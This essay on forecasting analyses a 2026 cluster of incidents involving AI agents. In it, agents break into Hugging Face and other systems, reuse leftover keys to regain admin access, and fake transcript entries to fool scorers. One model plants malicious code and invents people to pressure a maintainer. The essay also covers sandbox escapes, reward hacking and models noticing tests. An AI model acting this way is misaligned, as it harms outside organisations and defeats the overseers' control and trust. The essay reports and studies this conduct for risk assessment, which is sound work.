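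The test itself pushed agents towards cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do. Counting runs therefore misses the extra exposure from longer ones.

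The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers, but assumed the scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating.

Unlike flight recorder data, these transcripts can contain faked entries. In about 7% of them, agents had faked some entries to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They also had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

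### What people thought the cluster meant

Mills reports that some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view, describing the attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The agents also lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In later experiments, the instructions and software from one of those products reduced the models' tendency to break into systems by more than 99%.

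The weakness of this view is that developers want models to be persistent and to work well together, so two of the three conditions will become more common. Agents have also gone beyond their limits when not all three conditions were present. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have set up unauthorised message boards too.

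Throughout the summer, many security experts publicly blamed poor defences. Fried and Sabin report their view that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) accepted that AI was making real progress in hacking but urged people to keep the attack in perspective. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was more critical, describing OpenAI's announcement in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as primarily publicity and secondarily an admission of fault.

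Hutchins has a point about incentives, because a company looks better if people think its model is formidable than if they think its network was badly built. The argument about poor defences is strongest for Anthropic and Meta, whose agents had an open connection. It is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents exploited several previously unknown flaws and found a new way out soon after staff closed the first.

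Others thought the attack showed that AI had reached a new level. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner (2026)). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

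The attack was more impressive for its scale and speed than for its efficiency. According to Hugging Face, most of the attackers' 17,600 actions failed. A human team that failed so often would probably have run out of time or patience, but the agents could keep trying.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was most struck by the jump in scale. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of a model cheating on a task involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days, and some sacrificed their own tasks to help the others. Cotra personally judged that the July events were more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking control of an AI company. Cotra also expected that agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company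 within another six months.

"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The comparison is also between what the public knew early in the year and the results of an unusually thorough investigation. OpenAI has since disclosed incidents from October and January, so part of the jump comes from better detection. But none of those older cases involved anything like a thousand agents working together, so the increase in scale is probably real.

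Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, gave Fried and Sabin two explanations. "I think it's a combination," Chen said, of models improving faster than OpenAI expected and things inside the company that it could fix.

This explanation fits the evidence best, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed. Weak security was essential to most of the incidents. Anthropic, for example, believes that none of its four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But if security was no worse in 2026 than in 2025, it explains how the agents got out, not why the incidents became more frequent or more serious. Something else must have changed, and in 2026 the models, the number and length of the test runs, and how hard people were looking for incidents all changed within a few months.

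## Controlled tests of whether models crossed a threshold

In a controlled test, researchers give several models the same tasks under the same conditions and search every transcript in the same way, so exposure and the detection rate are equal for all the models. If one model still causes more incidents than another, either the models differ or the gap is due to chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large.

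### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) incident came closer to a controlled test than any other real incident in 2026. Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI ran seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 of 43 because it covers only Mythos 5. The other numbers below come from UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

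| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The interval is the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, assuming the runs were independent. On that assumption, if Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a gap this wide would appear about one time in 50.

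But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because of such messages, the comparison without them would be 3 of 37 against 1 of 35. Chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

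The conditions didn't fully match either. All the agents had internet access and ran without the filters that normally block hacking, but UK AISI had designed the test to compare two ranges, not seven models. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. A model with more of those runs would look worse than it was. But the mistake can't explain all the misbehavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

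These runs are therefore a good reason to suspect that Mythos 5 was different, but they don't reliably measure how different. They are even less useful for identifying a capability threshold, which would require knowing how weaker models behave in the same position.

### Repeating the incident in simulation

The worst of the 19 unsanctioned actions came during a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

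*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave an agent a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of the failed attempts so far. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge.

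Anthropic's own tests included a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into another organisation. A second test used ordinary programming jobs that an agent couldn't finish without crossing its sandbox boundary.

| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
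|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |

Part of the severe-action column looks like a threshold. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 as weaker at hacking than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and rates both Opus models as much weaker than Mythos 5. The severe-action rates rise in the same order, from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5. A forecaster who had only these four models would have found a convincing link between hacking ability and harm.

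Hacking ability alone can't explain why Mythos 5 was so unusual. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's hacking tests, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often and almost never attempted UK AISI's supply-chain attack. Opus 5.5 never attempted the attack, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates it at least as capable at hacking as Mythos 5.1.

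The sandbox column doesn't fit a threshold, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the oldest models tested, tried to escape most often. A burst of attempted sandbox escapes in the summer of 2026 would have been poor evidence of a new ability, since older models given the same task would have tried about as often.

By contrast, OpenAI's newer models attempted the attack more often in UK AISI's test. GPT-5.5 never attempted it, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. A forecaster would expect this rise if ability were driving the incidents. However, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described its tool results as fake in 89% of runs, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

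There is a similar doubt about the improvement in Anthropic's models. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility, while working, that its alignment was being tested. The later Claude models suspected this much more often, and models that suspect it generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall in the attack rate comes from better behaviour and how much from models noticing the test.

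Tests may also be biased toward overstating the danger, because an agent may be more willing to attack a simulated company than a real one. In Anthropic's hacking test, every model that did severe harm had first concluded, correctly, that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

One result does suggest that ability affects the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning of agents that stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 and the later models mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of a practical obstacle, such as being unable to register an email account. A more skilful model with the same willingness to attack would get past more of those obstacles, so its attack rate would be higher.

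### From a rate to a number of events

In the experiments where Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, 100,000 runs would produce about 1,500 attempts.

Those experiments gave the agent no other way to complete its task, but most real runs do. If one real run in 200 leaves the agent no other way, 100,000 runs would include 500 such cases and produce seven or eight attempts. Developers rarely publish how often agents face that situation.

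When an event never happens in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A model with no attacks in 100 runs might therefore attack up to 3% of the time. Anthropic's first review found one incident in 47,000 runs. To show that a model has a lower rate than that, a tester would need about 141,000 runs with no incidents.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.3% in UK AISI's test and 33% in Anthropic's. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions and used a second AI model to try to draw out bad behaviour. It is reasonable to compare two models within one test, but not to estimate the number of harmful actions in real use by multiplying either rate by the number of runs.

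### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A threshold would be easiest to recognise if models went abruptly from failing a task to doing it reliably. In 2022, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that this often happens. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behave this way, tests on today's model give little warning about the next one.

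Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of the jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. If the score is instead the share of correct digits, it rises steadily from 50% to 90%. They found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

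The reply is convincing about what happens inside the models, but it is less useful to a forecaster than it seems. An attack on a real company also either succeeds or fails, so an agent that completes 29 of the 30 steps needed to break in has still failed.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes all 30 steps of the attack with probability p³⁰. That is about 4% when p is 90%, 21% when p is 95%, and 40% when p is 97%. Cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 3% therefore makes a model more than nine times as likely to complete the whole attack. Somebody who saw only the completed attacks would think the model had crossed a threshold, even though no single step has one.

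One real task of this kind is UK AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the task, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The simple formula doesn't quite fit these results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that averaged 16 steps before its first failure would finish about 22% of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46% of the time. The actual figures were zero and 30%. With so few attempts, this could be luck, but more likely a few late steps are much harder than the rest. A model that learns one of those steps will improve more abruptly than the formula predicts.

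The assumption of independence also fails in another way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models become less accurate as a task goes on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context make further mistakes more likely. Models that reason before each step largely avoided this. For long attacks, the gap in success rates between a model that rarely makes errors and one that makes them slightly more often is therefore probably wider than p³⁰ suggests.

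Some jumps may be due to luck in training. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. Some learned the task and others failed, with few in between, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A developer usually trains only one model of the largest size, so it may see a sudden leap even if the chance of success rose smoothly with size. A competitor with an equally large model may see no leap. If this also holds for frontier models, it weakens the argument that developers at the same stage should start having incidents at the same time.

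Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models' abilities and tendencies might both change suddenly as the models grow.

### Ability and propensity

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Given an opening, an agent causes an incident only if it tries and succeeds:

incidents per opening = chance of trying × chance of succeeding

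Suppose one model tries to break in at 10% of openings and succeeds in 4% of its attempts, while another tries at 1% and succeeds in 40%. Both cause four break-ins per 1,000 openings. The second is ten times as capable, but a list of successful break-ins wouldn't show the difference. A list that included failed attempts would, since the first model fails 96 times per 1,000 openings and the second only six.

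Some incidents require almost no ability. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. Haiku 4.5 was an older model from the company's smallest line, and many earlier agents could have filled in a web form. The incident should be included in any count of agents acting on real websites, but its likelihood ratio for a new capability threshold is close to 1.

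Anthropic has also run an experiment that comes close to changing propensity while holding ability fixed. It built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face and made the exploits easy, so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack. Anthropic had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged *reward hacking* (getting a high score through a shortcut that the task's designer didn't intend). That version attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

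The two versions presumably had similar hacking skills, and the exploits were easy for both, so the training is the obvious explanation. OpenAI found something similar in its own case, where some of the training had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. But the test leaves out the hardest part of the real attack, in which OpenAI's agents had to discover unknown flaws. A much weaker model could not have done that, however willing it was.

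Instructions can change propensity as well, without retraining. Anthropic replayed the run in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, starting from about when the agent found the company's website. With nothing changed, the agent interacted with the company's systems in 69% of replays, though often only by reading pages. A record showing that the business was real and several years old made no difference. A banner forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

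Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed its supply-chain attack after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence to the agent's summary of its work so far, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once the summary contained about four, the model would usually answer, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

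When asked directly, the model recognized that it was about to harm a real person, so its behavior is hard to attribute to a missing ability. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training taught it to judge such questions correctly but not to apply the answer in the middle of a long, difficult task, though they don't know enough about its training to be sure.

Ability and propensity also need separate tests. For example, when METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, it tested how well the model could do AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more capable than Opus 5 and much less likely than recent models to act outside its limits. If that is right, a fall in incidents after September 2026 would not be evidence that models had become less capable.

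### Which measures moved first

Scores on tests of hacking ability rose before the most serious incidents. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded on 73% of them. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished a cyber range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. That version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

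TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that in February 2026, UK AISI shortened its estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double from eight months to 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well ahead of even that faster trend.

So a forecaster who followed these tests had about two months' notice before the attack on Hugging Face, and learned more about the models' skill from them than from any incident made public by then. OpenAI's first unauthorised uploads and Anthropic's January break-in, which were milder, came before the jump in the spring, but nobody outside the companies could have used them as a warning because they didn't become public until September.

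METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Given such a steady trend, it would be unsurprising for agents to carry out long, multi-step attacks eventually. But a smooth curve has no obvious threshold, so the trend can't be used to show that models crossed one in the summer of 2026 unless someone had decided beforehand what length of task is dangerous.

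In an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, after the cluster, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Models improving at that pace would reach every capability threshold sooner. But the estimate is about the speed of research and was not meant to explain the break-ins. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

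Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. In September it had reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In November it cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not the break-ins or anything it had observed in current models. Anyone who had read the summer's cluster as a sign that Anthropic would soon reach a policy threshold would have been right by coincidence.

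The incidents did change Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still described Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, as posing "very low" alignment risk. Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions at UK AISI began the next day. By September 1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incident disclosures.

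The incidents therefore came after tests had shown hacking ability, but before tests had shown a propensity to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. Such exercises are now a standard part of its testing.

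## How people read near misses and how forecasters should update

The attack on Hugging Face did no major damage. People may conclude from this either that the danger was exaggerated or that Hugging Face was lucky. Psychologists have found that people tend to draw the first, more comforting conclusion from a near miss.

### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck (a near miss). Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one who failed.

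Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley used a computer simulation in which students ran a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Feeling safer after a near miss could be sensible, because if nobody knows how dangerous something is, surviving it is evidence that the danger is small. But Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure any less likely.

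A single harmless escape should be only slightly reassuring. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of agent escapes that do serious harm is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a hundred. One harmless escape lowers the probability of the one-in-ten rate from 50% to 48%, and thirty in a row lower it to about 5%. Each escape is also proof that escapes happen, which may matter more than the absence of harm.

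Experts, like everyone else, mistake near misses for signs of safety. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had been through a near miss bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate, whether they were members of the public or specialists in risk and natural disasters. This conflicts with a claim in AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* that safety professionals, almost alone, routinely see near misses as warnings. Perhaps they do so at work, where it is their job, but not when choosing insurance.

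The wording of a near miss can reverse its effect on risk-taking. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that a harmless near miss makes people more optimistic in general but does not change their appetite for risk.

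People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency and predicts how someone will respond to a near-miss disaster.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack caused no major damage, and they ran commands on 41 servers of a company that had never agreed to take part in a test. An accurate description could start with either fact. If a forecaster's estimate changes depending on which comes first, the forecaster is responding to the wording. One way to check for this is to write up the incident both ways and estimate again a day later.

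### Forecasters' records on AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

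Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. In August 2025, Todd also predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September of that year.

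These errors are less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and progress followed the fast one. If other forecasters did the same, a long list of misses is closer to one repeated mistake than to dozens of separate ones.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more accurate forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also close on most of the other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The 2026 incidents also involved hacking, so forecasters should probably start somewhat above the consensus probability that models will soon cross a hacking threshold.

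Forecasters do not necessarily underestimate harm. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. AI's test scores rose much faster than its effects on the world.

It is unclear whether forecasters changed their minds after July 2026, because no forecasting platform or expert panel appears to have published a comparison of its estimates before and after the first disclosures. The best prospect for such a comparison is a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the risk of various catastrophes every week. However, the Forecasting Research Institute launched it only on September 11, when most of the summer's disclosures were already public, according to its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The announcement also cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and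 2% by 2050, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

The dashboard could still record how forecasts respond to later clusters. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own web searches before forecasting. A burst of news stories would reach all the models at once, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

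Many people's expectations had already shifted before the first disclosures. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded on July 3, Wiblin went through the reasons, including soaring revenue and coding agents that suddenly became useful in December 2025. A survey that found more concern in August than a year earlier could reflect either those developments or the break-ins.

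### Whether any event can settle the argument

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) will make everyone agree that it is close. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

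The essay argues that signs of AGI are like the smoke because someone can always explain them away. AI's first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. Even insiders can miss what is coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped achieve it.

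The argument about first feats also applies to incidents. The first break-ins will tend to happen where safeguards are worst, so people can blame each one on bad safeguards, often correctly. This happened with the open connection at Irregular.

A sceptic could reply that a forecast isn't necessarily bad because it never changes. One commenter on the essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of further rolls is still 20 just before the final roll, and nobody has made an error. Another commenter pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. This suggests that a group could pick a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and train itself to act on it, without first agreeing on what the sign proves.

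The rival view is that warning shots change minds. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A typical warning shot is an AI that tries to break out of a lab, while a fire alarm would be an achievement that people widely agreed meant AGI was near. By these definitions, 2026 had several warning shots but still no fire alarm.

The developers' responses are the clearest evidence that the near-miss incidents had an effect. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, citing the incidents. OpenAI set up a procedure for disclosing near misses that no law requires it to report.

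Evidence about wider opinion is weaker. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) observed in late September that concern about AI had "gone mainstream", but attributed this to remarks by current and former Anthropic employees about human extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A single survey measures concern at one time, so it can't show that the incidents raised it.

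Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disagreeing about what the signs mean. Some at OpenAI still regarded the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while others thought it was a turning point. But unlike the students in the smoky room, the companies changed their behaviour despite the disagreement.

### An update on the 2026 cluster

To update, a forecaster needs a claim that could be false. One example is that between March and July 2026, the best models of at least two developers became able to break into a reasonably well-defended company network in one attempt out of ten. If this is false, more test runs, faulty test environments, more searching and chance produced the reports without any such jump in capability. We assume a prior of 20% for the claim.

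The crude approach is to call each of the seven lines in the earlier table of 2026 incidents twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratios then multiply to 128, which raises the estimate from 20% to 97%.

A more careful forecaster counts incidents that share a cause as one and weighs each piece of evidence in light of the evidence before it. The probabilities below are subjective estimates.

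| Evidence | Probability if models crossed | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face using unknown flaws | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| About 95% of the attackers ran on one unreleased, very persistent model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Break-ins through the open connection at Irregular (Anthropic and Meta) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
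| Some incidents date from before March 2026 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Disclosures bunched between July and September | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

The ratios multiply to about 4, so the estimate rises from 20% to 50%.

The attack on Hugging Face accounts for most of the update because it required the most skill. The unreleased model's share of the attackers is slight evidence against an industry-wide jump, since OpenAI had trained that model in an environment that rewarded some of this behaviour. The evidence is only slight because the model also ran about 90% of the agents known to have used the message board, so it would be expected to make up a large share of the attackers.

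The break-ins through Irregular are counted once because a single mistake made them all possible. Weak passwords alone would justify a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the agents kept going for many hours, which older models might not have managed. The British case gets little weight because the model that behaved worst, Mythos 5, had already been involved in one of those break-ins.

OpenAI's unauthorised uploads in October 2025 and Anthropic's break-in in January 2026 came too early for a jump in the spring to explain them. They were milder, so they lower the estimate only a little. The bunching of disclosures has no effect on the estimate, because the search that followed Hugging Face's announcement of the attack would have turned up old incidents whether or not models had recently improved.

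In controlled tests on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, models went from never finishing the attack to finishing it three times in ten, and by May six times in ten. If the probability of such results is 0.8 when models have crossed the threshold and 0.1 when they have not, the likelihood ratio is 8. The second probability is not lower because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. Tests of willingness have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this threshold, since some older models tried to leave their sandboxes more often than newer, more capable ones.

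These test results came out before the public knew of any of the break-ins. A forecaster who followed them would have raised their estimate from 20% to 67% by the end of May. The July attack would have surprised them less, because models that do this well on a simulated network might manage one real attack in tens of thousands of runs even if they fell short of the threshold. Halving the attack's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 gives a final estimate of 80%. The cluster therefore raises the estimate by 13 percentage points for a forecaster who had read the tests, compared with 30 for one who ignored them.

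The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Incidents alone | Incidents and tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Prior of 5% instead of 20% | 17% | 46% |
| Prior of 50% | 80% | 94% |
| The attack was twice as probable without a crossing | 33% | 67% |
| The attack depended heavily on the persistent model's training (ratio 0.4 instead of 0.8) | 33% | 67% |
| No incident happened before March (ratio 1.2) | 60% | 86% |
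| Irregular's connection had been open for a year without incident (ratio 4) | 75% | 92% |
| Five break-ins through Irregular counted separately | 74% | 92% |
| Bunched disclosures counted as evidence (ratio 3) | 75% | 92% |
| Simulated networks are a poor guide (test ratio 3) | 50% | 60% |

The estimate would rise to 75% if a forecaster counted the Irregular break-ins separately, treated the bunched disclosures as evidence, or learned that the connection had been open for a year. The first two would be errors and the third an important discovery, but someone who saw only the final figure couldn't tell which had produced it.

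The prior matters at least as much as any of the evidence. Two reasonable people could easily start with priors of 5% and 50%, and after seeing the same facts they would end up at 46% and 94%. Most of that disagreement is about how fast hacking ability was already improving, so they would do better to argue about that than about the incidents.

### A procedure for the next cluster

The same steps would work for another burst of reports. Before starting, the forecaster should write down the threshold, the prior and the date. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI wouldn't achieve within two years, and got two tentative answers after a long silence. Forecasters can similarly ask themselves which incidents would surprise them if they happened before next summer. If they can't name any, they have no basis for treating an incident in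 that period as a surprise.

1. **Date each event by when it happened.** If only the publication date is known, leave the event out of any argument about timing.
2. **Divide by exposure.** Count the runs in which the incident was possible. If the developer hasn't published that number, do the calculation with a low guess and a high one, and keep both answers.
3. **Merge common causes.** Look for a shared contractor, tool, model or type of training. Incidents that share one get a single line, with a little extra weight for whatever differs between them.
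4. **Check the base rate.** Estimate how often a cluster this large would appear if models hadn't changed, allowing for all the other clusters that would have seemed just as striking.
5. **Look for controlled tests.** The most useful kind puts an older model and a newer one in the same situation and counts failed attempts as well as successes.
6. **Update.** Take the evidence in order, and judge each piece given what came before. Then change the two shakiest assumptions and report the range.

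The forecaster could not do Step 2 properly for the 2026 cluster because OpenAI has not published how many runs had access to the leaky service. The figure of 0.15 for an attack without a crossing is therefore partly a guess about exposure. If there were ten times as many runs as the forecaster assumed, 0.15 is too low.

If six months passed with more runs, equally thorough searches and no serious break-ins, that would also be evidence, but more of better safeguards or behaviour than of lost ability.

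### Ability, propensity and safeguards

An incident usually requires that a model can do something, that it tries to, and that a safeguard fails to stop it. The worked update covered only ability. A forecaster should estimate each of the three factors separately, because the same incident can be strong evidence about one and useless for another.

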